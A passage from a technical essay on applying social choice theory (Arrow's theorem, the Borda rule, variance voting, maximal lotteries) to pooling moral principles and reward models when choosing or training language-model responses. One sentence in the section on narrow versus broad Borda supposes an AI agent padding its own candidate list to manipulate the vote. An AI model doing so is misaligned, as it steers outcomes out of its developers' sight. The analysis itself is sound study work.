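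A pooled ranking has to break the cycle, so for at least one pair it must reverse the order that two of the three theories give, or at least declare a tie. The Borda rule gives the young man 1.1 points, the mother 1.0 and the graduate 0.9, so it ranks the young man above the graduate, although only consequentialism does so.

Suppose a rule breaks the cycle at this pair and also satisfies independence. Now change the rankings. Consequentialism ranks the young man first, the graduate second and the mother last. The other two theories both put the graduate first, and may rank the young man and the mother in either order. Three things follow:

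1. Each theory orders the young man and the graduate as it did before, so by independence the young man is still at least level with the graduate.
2. All three theories rank the graduate above the mother, so by Pareto the pooled ranking does too.
3. By transitivity, the young man is above the mother.

But the other two theories could have ranked the young man and the mother either way, so consequentialism alone decides this pair. Repeating the argument with other pairs shows that it decides every pair, which makes it a dictator. If the rule had broken the cycle at a different pair, another theory would have been the dictator.

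With more than three theories, the same argument applies to three groups of theories, so one group controls every pair. Splitting that group in two and repeating the argument eventually narrows it to a single theory. The argument doesn't use the credences, so no choice of weights avoids the conclusion.

### What each rule gives up

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Borda rule | Independence |
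| Pairwise majority | Ordering |
| My Favourite Theory | No dictator |
| My Favourite Option | Independence and Pareto |
| Ranking only where all principles agree | Ordering |

Pairwise majority ranks one option above another if the principles favoring it have more total credence than those favoring the other. It satisfies the other four conditions as long as no principle has more than half the credence. A principle with 51% decides every comparison in which it favors one option, so it is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

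My Favourite Option violates Pareto because it counts only first-place rankings. If the principle of avoiding harm also ranked B first in the novel example, the other three responses would tie at zero, even if every principle ranked A above C and D.

Ranking only where all principles agree is safe but ranks few pairs. For the novelist, it puts A above C and D and leaves every other pair unranked. Weakening the ordering condition in a different way doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, the other conditions still force an oligarchy. This is a group of principles whose shared preference on any pair becomes the pooled ranking, and the pooled ranking never reverses a strict preference of any member.

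The Borda rule's violation of independence is easy to produce in the novel example. Avoiding harm originally ranked the responses A, D, C, B. Suppose it ranks them A, B, D, C instead, so that B moves from last place to second:

| Response | Original total | Total after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Avoiding harm still favours A over B, and the other two principles still favour B over A. But B now wins.

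B can rise from last place to second in the harm model's ranking without getting a higher score, although the new rank makes it sound less objectionable. The model originally scored A at 8, D at 6, C at 4 and B at 2. If it lowered D to 1.5 and C to 1, the new ranking would be A, B, D, C, with the scores for A and B unchanged. The user would get the plain answer instead of the gentle one because two other responses had received lower scores.

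The economist Ian Little raised an early objection to Arrow's condition. He argued that if people's tastes change, there is no reason why the new social order should correspond to the old one. This argument is more persuasive for a society than for a reward model. A developer who retrains the harm model to catch more evasive answers would not expect the retraining to change the choice between two answers whose scores stayed the same.

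### Changing the rankings and changing the options

People often confuse Arrow's independence with contraction consistency, the condition that removing losing options leaves the winners unchanged. Arrow's condition applies when the rankings change over a fixed set of responses, as can happen when a developer retrains a reward model. Contraction consistency matters when a developer draws a new sample, because the set of responses changes while the principles' judgments stay the same.

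A rule can satisfy either condition without the other. Suppose a developer follows the honesty model when the number of candidates is even and the harm model when it is odd. Arrow's independence holds because, for any fixed candidate set, one principle decides the order of every pair. But the rule returns B from the original four responses and A if D is missing. If the developer instead scores candidates with the broad version of the Borda rule, which ranks all conceivable responses, removing a candidate never changes the order of the others. But a change in how a principle ranks other conceivable responses could still reverse A and B.

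### What richer information buys

Arrow assumed that only rankings carry usable information. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by letting each voter supply numbers and specifying which features of those numbers are meaningful. MacAskill and colleagues borrow this approach when they match the decision rule to the information moral theories provide.

Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still applies when score differences within each principle are meaningful, if the principles have no common unit. Once principles supply scores, independence requires the order of A and B to depend only on each principle's scores for A and B. The harm principle scores A at 8 and B at 2. If the zero and the unit of its scale are both arbitrary, these scores carry the same information as 1 and 0, or 0.51 and 0.50, which is only that A scores higher. The size of a gap is informative only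 in comparison with another gap, which involves at least one more response, and independence excludes that response.

If the models' units are comparable, so that one point of honesty is worth a known number of points of harm, the developer can add the weighted scores. The order of A and B then depends only on their own scores, and the weighted sum satisfies all five conditions. The raw sum in the novel example also satisfies them, but it assumes that the models' units are comparable, and nothing about the models justifies that assumption. Dividing each model's scores by a fixed standard deviation estimated from many prompts, then adding them, also produces a weighted sum. This method satisfies independence within a prompt, but the developer has chosen the relative weights rather than discovered them.

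Variance voting derives its exchange rate from the candidate set instead of assuming one, so it gives up independence. In the novel example, it picked B by a margin of 0.26. Suppose the honesty model had penalized D's falsehood more heavily, scoring it −1 instead of 0. The standard deviation of the honesty scores would rise from 0.35 to 0.68, cutting B's lead over A on honesty from 1.98 standard deviations to 1.03. A would then win by 0.12, even though every score for A and B and every ranking would stay the same. Borda scores depend on the other responses' ranks, so this change would not affect them, but they did change when C and D fell below B on avoiding harm.

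Two other kinds of comparison would also be enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If levels were comparable across principles, a developer could choose the response whose lowest score is highest. That requires knowing whether a harm score of 2 is better or worse than an honesty score of 0.9. If every principle had a meaningful zero, the developer could count how many principles each response scores below zero on, and break ties with one principle chosen in advance. As with approval voting, an AI judge with an explicit standard could supply that zero, but a Bradley-Terry model could not.

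### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin keeps to rankings but relaxes independence, so that the pooled order of two responses can also depend on how many other responses each principle ranks between them. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) explains that the number of candidates in between gives some indication of how strong the preference is, with more candidates suggesting a stronger preference. The principle of avoiding harm originally ranked two responses between A and B but none after the change, so the weaker condition allows the winner to change.

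The Borda rule satisfies this condition because A's lead over B depends only on how many places separate them under each principle. The lead was originally 0.3 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2, and after the change it was 0.3 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. A scoring rule with points of 4, 2, 1 and 0 fails the condition because it makes the step from second to first place worth twice as much as the step from third to second, even though the two responses are adjacent in both cases.

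Whether the condition singles out the Borda rule depends on the number of options. Maskin's result, which Gendler reproves by another method, covers three options when voters can submit only three rankings that are rotations of one another, as in Hiring Decision. For three options when voters can submit any ranking, Gendler constructed other rules that satisfy Maskin's condition. These rules also treat all voters alike and all options alike, satisfy Pareto, and never leave an option worse off because it rose in someone's ranking.

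Those alternatives are ruled out when there are more than three options. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2025) assumes an unrestricted domain of rankings without ties, equal treatment of voters and options, and Maskin's condition. It proves that only three rules meet these assumptions for a finite electorate: the Borda rule, its reverse, and a rule that always declares a tie. The Pareto condition excludes the last two.

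The version of the theorem for infinitely many voters fits unequal credences well, even though it requires equal treatment of voters. It sets the total size of the electorate to one and describes an election by the share of voters behind each ranking. If those shares are credences, equal treatment means only that the result depends on how much credence each ranking has, not on which theory supplies it. Pareto also excludes the pathological exceptions that infinite electorates allow. Since most candidate sets contain at least four responses, this is a stronger argument for the Borda rule than the one from three options.

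The argument still assumes that the number of places between two responses is good evidence of the strength of a model's preference. This can fail, as it does with the harm model's revised scores. A stayed at 8 and B at 2, so the preference for A over B was just as strong, but the number of responses between them fell from two to none. Maskin's condition, like MacAskill and colleagues' case for the Borda rule, is most attractive when a developer can trust only the order of the scores.

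### Measuring how badly a rule fails

Arrow's conditions are all-or-nothing, so a rule fails independence whether it violates it once in a million cases or constantly. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) replaces two of the conditions with scores between 0 and 1.

The unanimity score is based on the pair of candidates whose pooled ranking the fewest voters agree with. If a share *M* of voters agrees on that pair, the score is *M*/(1 − *M*), capped at 1. In the novel example, the Borda order is A, B, D, C. The pair with the least agreement is A and B, where only 30% of the credence agrees, so the score is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The independence score measures how much the pooled order of the remaining candidates changes, on average, when one candidate is deleted. A version of Arrow's theorem holds for these measures. Any rule that always has a perfect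 independence score and a unanimity score above zero is a dictatorship.

Sana and colleagues tested five voting rules on 1,070 Scottish local elections and on simulated elections. The Borda rule consistently scored highest on both measures. The other four were plurality voting, two rules that give one point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates, and single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates in rounds. All four make less use of lower rankings than the Borda rule does.

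The comparison did not include pairwise majority, which has a perfect unanimity score whenever there is no cycle. The independence score also tests deletion, which Sana and colleagues treat as equivalent to Arrow's condition. A rule that uses only the current candidates' rankings and is perfectly stable under deletion satisfies Arrow's condition, because deleting everything except A and B would leave their order unchanged, so that order can depend only on how A and B are ranked against each other. The converse is false, as the rule that alternates between honesty and harm shows. The results are encouraging for the Borda rule, but they don't measure how often a revised reward model would reverse the order of two responses whose scores had stayed the same.

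### How often principles would produce cycles

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to drop the unrestricted domain condition. If the principles' rankings of real responses never produce a majority cycle, pairwise majority satisfies the other four conditions.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles can't occur when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite point on it, and likes options less the further they are from that point. Responses to a question about a dangerous chemical might fit this pattern if they differed only in how much detail they gave. The principle of avoiding harm might favour very little detail, helpfulness a lot, and a third principle an amount in between.

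The principles' rankings of the novelist's four responses are not single-peaked. If they were, the responses could be placed on a line so that the middle one of any three never came last among them, but B, C and D each come last among those three under one of the principles. The rankings do satisfy another condition, group separability, which requires that any set of three or more responses contain a smaller group that each principle ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest. B is first or last under every principle, and every principle ranks A above C and D. Pairwise majority therefore gives a consistent order of B, A, D, C.

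*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of structure makes it possible to rank AI models by several criteria at once. The study used HELM MMLU, a benchmark of language models' accuracy and efficiency on 57 academic subjects, and treated each metric as a voter. Across 83 sets of models and 42 combinations of three to six metrics, pairwise majority gave a transitive order in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

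However, four of the six metrics were closely related measures of accuracy. The results for combinations of three metrics show how much this matters:

| Metrics | Transitive majority order |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

Gordienko and colleagues searched for cycles among combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. Moral principles that a developer chooses because they conflict probably resemble the last row more than the first.

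Even 80.84% may be too optimistic for a training run, because cycles are rare in small sets, even when voters rank at random. Of the 83 sets of models, 30 had only three members, while GRPO often uses eight or more responses. If three equally weighted principles rank three responses at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or about 6%. Eight responses contain 56 groups of three, so random rankings would produce about three such cycles per prompt on average.

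Cycles are less likely among real responses than under random rankings, because some responses will be poor under every principle. Nobody appears to have measured how often moral principles produce cycles over responses sampled from a language model. A developer with several reward models could do so with little compute by scoring existing candidate sets and counting the cycles.

The answer would matter more for training than for selection. Gordienko and colleagues also examined 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tasks. Pairwise majority gave a full order on 40 of them and produced a cycle on another 21 where one model still beat all the others. Best-of-*n* selection needs only a winner, so it would work on all 61, while a method that needs a rank for every response would work on only 40.

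Separately, noise can change a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues recalculated one accuracy and two efficiency metrics on resampled questions. They included only cases that originally had no cycle, yet on average the winner stayed the same in only 87.1% of samples and the full order in 75.6%.

If cycles were rare, the case for pairwise majority would be stronger, but the Borda rule would still violate independence. The novelist's responses are group-separable both before and after the principle of avoiding harm moves B to second place. Pairwise majority ranks B above A both times, while the Borda rule reverses their order. A developer could extend Black's rule to full rankings, using the majority order where there is one and Borda totals otherwise. But that combined rule covers every possible set of rankings, so by Arrow's theorem it must also violate independence for some of them.

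## How the other sampled responses change the winner

Arrow's independence condition concerns changes in the principles' rankings. The Borda result can also change while every ranking stays the same, if the language model happens to produce different responses. In the novel example, the gentle answer A beats the plain answer B by 2.3 to 2.1. Suppose the model had never produced D, the false claim that the book is ready. Every principle ranks D below A, so D could not have won. Without it, the points are:

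| Response | Avoiding harm (0.3) | Honesty (0.4) | Respect for autonomy (0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

With D removed, B wins by 1.4 to 1.3. A loses a full point because it ranks above D under every principle, while B loses only 0.7 because it ranks below D on avoiding harm. Removing the evasive answer C instead gives the same totals. If the sample contains at most one copy of each response, the user therefore gets the gentle answer A over the plain answer B only when both bad answers, C and D, are also in the sample.

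Variance voting still picks B if either C or D is removed, but its margin rises from 0.26 to 0.37 without C and to 0.31 without D. In other cases, removing a response can change its winner too.

### Whether deleting a loser should matter

The Borda rule violates contraction consistency, the condition that removing losing options leaves the winners unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues show this with Hiring Decision. The young man wins against the single mother and the graduate, but if the mother is no longer available, the graduate beats him by 60 to 40.

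The violation arises in the narrow version of the rule, which ranks only the options at hand, but not in the broad version, which ranks all conceivable options. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, partly because they think it works better for theories that cannot be compared, though they say it would be reasonable to disagree. Their other arguments concern money pumps, tactical voting and how hard the broad version is to use, and each applies differently when the options are a random sample.

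A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards, such as trading A for B, B for C, and C for a slightly worse version of A. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that money-pump arguments succeed, and cite work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Money pumps are hardly a concern for best-of-*n* selection, which returns one response and never trades it. Training is more like a series of trades, because each step changes which responses the next step compares. If three responses form a majority cycle, another response beats whichever one becomes common and can eventually replace it. The developer could keep paying for computation without the model settling on an answer.

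In Hiring Decision, a voter who shared the virtue theory's ranking could vote tactically, pretending to rank the graduate first so that the graduate is hired instead of the young man. MacAskill and colleagues reply, as before, that theories cannot pretend. But a sampled set can also be manipulated by changing the candidates, even if every ranking is sincere. Nehring (2018) points out in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* that adding enough suitable dominated options can make any Pareto-efficient option the Borda winner. An option is dominated if every voter ranks the same other option above it, and Pareto-efficient if it is not dominated. Someone who controls the sampling can therefore influence the vote without changing the reward models or the credences, for example by adding an older model's outputs to the set. GRPO doesn't directly reward the model for padding the set with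 bad responses, since training lowers the probability of those responses too. An AI agent that drafted its own list of candidates and then submitted it to a vote would have more opportunity to manipulate the result.

The strongest practical argument for the narrow version is that nobody can say where an option ranks among all conceivable options. This is just as true of text if every possible string of characters counts as an option. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so any two sensible responses would rank close to the top under every principle. But a developer can draw thousands of responses from a fixed language model and count how many rank below a given one. This is a usable substitute for the broad version, although the developer has to choose the model.

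Nehring also gives a reason to tolerate some reversals: a losing option may carry information about the others. D ranks between A and B on avoiding harm, which suggests that A is well ahead of B. But the developer already knows that the harm model scored A at 8 and B at 2, so D's rank adds information only if the developer distrusts those scores. Even then, a single response is weak evidence.

### The Borda score as a win rate

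Although the Borda total depends on which responses the model happened to produce, it estimates a quantity that does not. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score relative to a comparison distribution, the probability distribution from which the competing responses come. With principles in place of judges, and *Q* for the comparison distribution, a response's win rate is

$$W(y) = \sum_i c_i \left[\Pr_{y'\sim Q}\big(r_i(y')<r_i(y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_{y'\sim Q}\big(r_i(y')=r_i(y)\big)\right]$$

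*W* is the chance that *y* beats a random response from *Q* under a principle picked at random in proportion to credence, with ties counting as half a win. In a candidate set of *G* responses, each response faces *G* − 1 others, so its Borda total divided by *G* − 1 estimates *W*. If the others are independent draws from *Q*, the estimate is correct on average. In ordinary training, *Q* is the distribution of the current model's responses to the prompt.

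For a single principle and a true win rate of *p*, the standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{G-1}}$$

With eight responses and a true win rate of one half, the standard deviation of the observed win rate is about 0.19. A response that is exactly average on honesty could easily appear to beat 30% or 70% of the alternatives. Adding principles does not substitute for adding responses, because all the principles rank the same sample.

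To see how often this changes the winner, suppose the model is equally likely to produce A, B, C or D each time. A then has a slightly higher win rate than B. The last column of the table shows how often B nevertheless wins among random sets that contain at least one copy of each:

| Responses in the set | Standard error at a win rate of one half | Sets in which B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 56% |
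| 8 | 0.19 | 43% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 23% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 5% |

With eight responses, the number Choi and colleagues used, the choice between the gentle answer and the plain one is not much better than chance. This matters most for best-of-*n*, where the user sees the result of a single draw. In training, the errors partly cancel over many steps if the developer uses the summed ranks directly. A larger problem for training is that *Q* itself changes.

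### The 40% threshold

Net scores make the effect of changing *Q* easiest to see. A response's net score is its chance of ranking above a comparison response minus its chance of ranking below it, which equals 2*W* − 1. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities of A and B under *Q*, and let *m* be the combined probability of C and D, so that *a* + *b* + *m* = 1.

A loses to B by 0.7 to 0.3, a margin of −0.4, and beats C and D by a margin of 1. B beats each of the other three by a margin of 0.4. Therefore

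$$N(A) = m - 0.4b, \qquad N(B) = 0.4a + 0.4m$$

$$N(A) - N(B) = m - 0.4(a+b+m) = m - 0.4$$

A wins only if C and D together make up more than 40% of the comparison distribution. How the rest is split between A and B makes no difference. In the original set, C and D were half of the responses, so A won. Without D, C was a third of the responses, so B won. If avoiding harm has credence *h* and the other two principles share the rest, the threshold is 1 − 2*h*. It falls to 30% if *h* is 0.35 and rises to 50% if *h* is 0.25.

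This is why continued training on the summed ranks can reverse the original result, as described earlier. The gentle answer can even go from encouraged to discouraged. A's net score is 0.4 when all four responses are equally common, but if B makes up 60% of the responses and C and D together make up only 10%, A's score falls to 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, below the average of zero.

Two developers with the same principles, credences and reward models could also get different answers because one started with a better language model. If half of the first model's responses are evasive or misleading, compared with 30% of the second's, the first developer's vote favours A and the second's favours B. The rate at which a model writes bad answers seems irrelevant to which of two better answers a novelist should receive. Someone who likes A as a compromise can still defend it, but they should do so by comparing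 A with B, not by counting the worse responses sampled alongside them.

### Larger sets and fixed references

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the noise, but halving the standard error takes about four times as many. Choi and colleagues used 1,024 responses per training step, 8 for each of 128 prompts. At 64 per prompt, the same total would cover only 16 prompts, and every principle reward model would still have to score every response. Larger sets also estimate the win rate against the current model more accurately, but the distribution of responses, and so the win rate, still changes as the model learns.

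The best selection rule can also depend on the size of the set. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, compared two ways of choosing among sampled answers to exam questions. One returned the answer an AI judge ranked first, and the other returned the most common answer. With two samples, the judge's choice was right 13.5 percentage points more often. With 16, it was right 0.3 points less often, which is within the margin of error. The cost of judging rose from $0.10 to $6.28 per 1,000 extra correct answers as the set grew from two to 14.

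In sets of eight, the best rule combined the two, weighting votes for each answer by the judge's ranking. Its accuracy was about 71%, compared with 64% for the most common answer and 69% for the judge's first choice. These questions have correct answers, and repeated agreement is some evidence of correctness, but this may not hold for moral dilemmas. Still, a developer who has tested a pooling rule on small sets should test it again before using it on large ones.

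A developer can keep the comparison distribution from changing by scoring candidates against a fixed set of reference responses for each prompt, perhaps collected from a frozen copy of the model. Each candidate's score is the share of reference responses it beats, so deleting one candidate cannot reorder the rest. This is close to the broad version of the Borda rule, with the reference responses standing in for all conceivable options.

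*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) trains language models on a reward of this kind. A response's quantile reward is the share of a frozen reference model's responses that score no higher than it does. The reference responses and their scores can be computed once, before training. On LeetCode programming problems, the method raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for the best alternative tested. Generating more reference responses improved the results but required more computation before training. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that the same kind of transformation gives identical rewards after any strictly increasing rescaling of the original scores, so it removes the units as Borda points do.

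Matrenok and colleagues worked with a single reward, but their method is easy to extend to several principles. If there are no ties, the credence-weighted sum of the quantile rewards is exactly *W*, with the frozen model as the comparison distribution. However, their training formula relies on the reward being spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the reference model's responses, which is true of one quantile reward but generally not of a weighted sum of several. The developer could convert the sum into a quantile again, which keeps the order and restores the even spread.

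A frozen set of reference responses also gets worse at distinguishing candidates as the model improves. If two new candidates beat all 20 reference responses on honesty, they tie on honesty, even if one is much more honest than the other. Replacing the reference responses with ones from a newer model separates the candidates again, but it also changes the distribution they are compared against, which may change the winner.

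Freezing the comparison distribution makes the result reproducible, but not necessarily correct. If C and D make up half of the frozen model's responses, A stays ahead of B even after the new model stops producing C and D. With a better frozen model, B would stay ahead instead. The developer still needs a reason to consider the frozen model a fair standard.

### Discounting bad responses, or using only head-to-head results

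Nehring proposes keeping the Borda rule's structure but weighting some comparisons more than others. The simplest version gives dominated options no weight. In the novel example, this removes C and D from the calculation and leaves B ahead of A.

Nehring's own rule weights each comparison by how many voters rank the competing option first. If credences count as votes, comparisons with B get a weight of 0.7 and comparisons with A get a weight of 0.3. A then scores 0.7 × −0.4 = −0.28 and B scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Adding more evasions and falsehoods would not change these scores, because no principle ranks such a response first.

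Both remedies make the result depend on judgments that a noisy reward model can easily get wrong. If the harm model mistakenly ranked D just above A, D would no longer be dominated, and the first remedy would count it in full. The second remedy also makes the weights on the comparisons depend on the credences. The proof that the Borda rule satisfies Updating Consistency then no longer works, so a developer could not rely on that property when adjusting the weight of a principle.

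A more radical remedy is to select responses using only their head-to-head results. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which assign a probability to each response instead of picking a single winner. One lottery beats another if, on average, voters prefer a response drawn from the first to one drawn from the second. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it, so B wins however many copies of C and D the sample contains.

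In a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among options. For Hiring Decision, it gives the mother a 20% chance of the job and the graduate and the young man 40% each. No other lottery beats this one, and removing an option that had no chance of selection would not change that. But a manager using it would hire the young man, whom MacAskill and colleagues consider the right choice, less than half the time.

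Halpern and colleagues report a theoretical advantage for this approach. In their model, judges' rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter η that sets how sharply choices track rewards. They evaluate a rule by dividing the best achievable average reward by the average reward the rule delivers, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. When η is large, this ratio is at most about η/2 for a maximal lottery, and no rule that uses only one anonymous comparison per judge can guarantee a lower ratio. For the Borda winner, the ratio can reach at least about η. The result supports head-to-head methods for pooling people's preferences, but it depends on averaging the judges' rewards on a common scale, which reward models for separate principles do not have.

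The method is also harder to train with, because its version for language models, Nash learning from human feedback, treats training as a game between two models and improves each against opponents generated from earlier stages of the same run. The method also shares the weakness of Condorcet methods discussed earlier, since it always selects the favourite of a principle with 51% of the credence.

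### The Borda vote inside a single reward model

The comparison distribution also matters to a developer who trains only one reward model and doesn't hold a vote. In the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and unrestricted scores, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to judges who disagree orders responses by their Borda scores.

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. At the best fit, changing the score of one response slightly cannot improve the predictions. Setting that derivative to zero gives, for every response *y* with positive probability under *Q*,

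$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]$$

The left side is the response's actual win rate, and the right side is the win rate the fitted model predicts. The right side is the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every response. So the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

Suppose 30% of the judges share the harm model's ranking of the novelist's four responses, 40% the honesty model's and 30% the autonomy model's. If the training data compares all pairs equally often, the fitted reward model gives A the highest score and predicts that about 57% of judges prefer A to B, but only 30% do. If the data leaves out D, the model gives B the highest score and predicts that about 46% prefer A to B. No single set of scores can reproduce all the judges' preferences, because 70% of them prefer B to A and B to C, but all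 of them prefer A to C. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise that depends on which comparisons are in the data.

Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in 1929 while working out how to score tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They assumed that the Bradley-Terry model accurately described the preferences. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to training from human feedback in 2024.

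A real reward model can rank responses differently from an ideal one because it computes all its scores from shared parameters, so improving its fit to one comparison can worsen its fit to another. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. The best fit for such a model sometimes ranks one response above another that every judge prefers, which the Borda rule never does.

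The winner also depends on how developers collect labels. If they take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, the model ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. B wins three contests and A wins two, so B comes first. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar result when only one judge labels each pair, which it describes as the usual practice. The fitted model then gives the highest score to the response that beats all the others in the data, if there is one.

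This guarantee covers only the recorded labels, not the whole population of judges. If one randomly chosen judge labels the pair A and B, there is a 30% chance that the label favours A. Taking the majority of several labels per pair would make that mistake less likely, but it costs more. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions another option from Hollender and Kraiczy, who found that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make the model respect unanimous preferences and pairwise majorities.

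*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, because the fitted score also depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons, modelled the labels and chose the loss. The same applies to a principle reward model whenever its judges disagree about the principle. Some judges of honesty may care most about false statements and others about misleading omissions. The honesty model's scores then reflect a vote between these judges, and the outcome depends on which responses are in the training data. Converting the scores to ranks removes their units but keeps the outcome of that vote. A developer who retrains the honesty model on responses from a newer language model could therefore change its ranking of two answers, even if the judges and their views of honesty stay the same.

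## Near-duplicate responses and overlapping principles

Language models often give the same answer several times in different words, and the Borda rule counts each version as a separate competitor. In the novel example, B wins by 1.4 to 1.3 when the candidates are A, B and D. Suppose the model produces D twice, telling the user in slightly different words that the book is ready, and every principle scores the two versions the same:

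| Response | Avoiding harm (0.3) | Honesty (0.4) | Respect for autonomy (0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| D, first version | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D, second version | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A now wins because the second version of D adds a full point to A but only 0.7 to B. The user gets the gentle answer instead of the plain one because the model worded the same false answer in two ways.

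Copies of the better answers have the opposite effect, so A, the gentle answer, can lose because the model gives it often. Adding one copy of A to the original four responses makes A and B tie, and adding a second makes B win. Each copy gives B another opponent that it beats by 70 to 30, while A only ties with its own copies.

Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common because a model's responses to a prompt cluster around a few kinds of answer, which the model can paraphrase, reorder or pad. Developers can often find and merge exact copies, but slightly different versions are harder to deal with and may become more common as models get better at paraphrasing.

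### Oddie's trolley case

The philosopher Graham Oddie made the same objection to the Borda rule with a case that MacAskill and colleagues discuss. Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five workers. She can do nothing, flick a switch that sends the train onto a track where it will kill one worker, or push a large man in front of the train, which kills him but stops it. She has credence in three theories:

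| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.4 | Flick, push, do nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 0.3 | Do nothing, then the other two tied |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 0.3 | Do nothing, flick, push |

Each option scores the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, weighted by credence in percentage points. Flicking the switch wins with 50 points, ahead of doing nothing with 40 and pushing with −90. Now suppose the switch can go left or right, with the same effect. Doing nothing rises to 60 points while each way of flicking the switch stays at 50, so Sophie should let the five workers die. Doing nothing gains 20 points from each extra way of flicking the switch, because principles with 60% of the credence rank it above flicking and those with 40% rank it below. The two ways of flicking tie with each other, so neither gains points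 from the other.

Variance voting has a milder form of the problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that value four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of values have a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two morally equivalent options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. Equalizing them again reduces the second theory's influence relative to the first by about 5%. In the novel example, variance voting picks B from A, B and D whether or not D has a second version, but the second version cuts B's margin from 0.37 to 0.29.

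### Giving each option a size

MacAskill and colleagues accept the objection and fix the rule with a measure, at Cotton-Barratt's suggestion. A measure gives every option a size, with the sizes summing to one, so that an option split in two also splits its size. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill gives the example that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea with the left hand at 3pm tomorrow. The Borda score then adds up sizes instead of counting options:

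$$b_i(a) = m(\text{options ranked below } a) - m(\text{options ranked above } a)$$

Here *m* is the total size of a set of options. If each of Sophie's three original options has a size of one third, flicking the switch gets 16.7 points, doing nothing 13.3 and pushing −30. Splitting the switch option into two options of size one sixth changes none of these scores. An uneven split would also leave them unchanged.

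The same remedy puts B back in first place in the novel example. If A, B and D each have a size of one third, B scores 0.27 and A scores 0.20. Those scores stay the same when D's third is split between two versions of D. For variance voting, the decision-maker weights each option by its size when computing the mean and variance.

A measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options, which would otherwise leave some Borda scores undefined. If the options ranked below a given one have sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total size is 1/2.

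### Sizes still decide the winner

A measure prevents splitting from changing the result, but the result still depends on the sizes. In the trolley case, doing nothing beats each of the other two options by 20 points, and flicking the switch beats pushing the man by 70. If *p* is the size of the pushing option, the lead of doing nothing over flicking the switch is

$$20 - 70p$$

Doing nothing therefore wins whenever pushing has a size below 2/7 (about 0.29), regardless of how the rest is divided between the other two options. If all three options are the same size, pushing is just above that threshold. Whether Sophie should flick the switch thus depends on whether pushing a man counts as a third or a quarter of what she could do, and none of the three theories specifies which.

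Tarsney doubts that a measure can be defined naturally without making the Borda rule implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts. For example, if an option's size reflected how many bodily movements could carry it out, whether Sophie should flick the switch could depend on how many places she could push the man from.

Treating options as the same when they have no morally relevant differences would merge the two ways of flicking the switch, but the decision-maker would still have to specify which differences matter and how large each merged option is. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney describes options by their non-normative properties, such as whether the agent believes that an option breaks a promise, but leaves open which properties should distinguish one option from another.

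### The Pluri-Borda rule

Nehring avoids assigning sizes to options by taking the weights from the rankings. The rule described earlier, which weights each comparison by how many voters rank the competing option first, is called the Pluri-Borda rule. Nehring interprets an option's score as the chance that, if two voters are drawn at random, the first prefers it to the second's favourite. When the voters are principles, they are drawn in proportion to credence.

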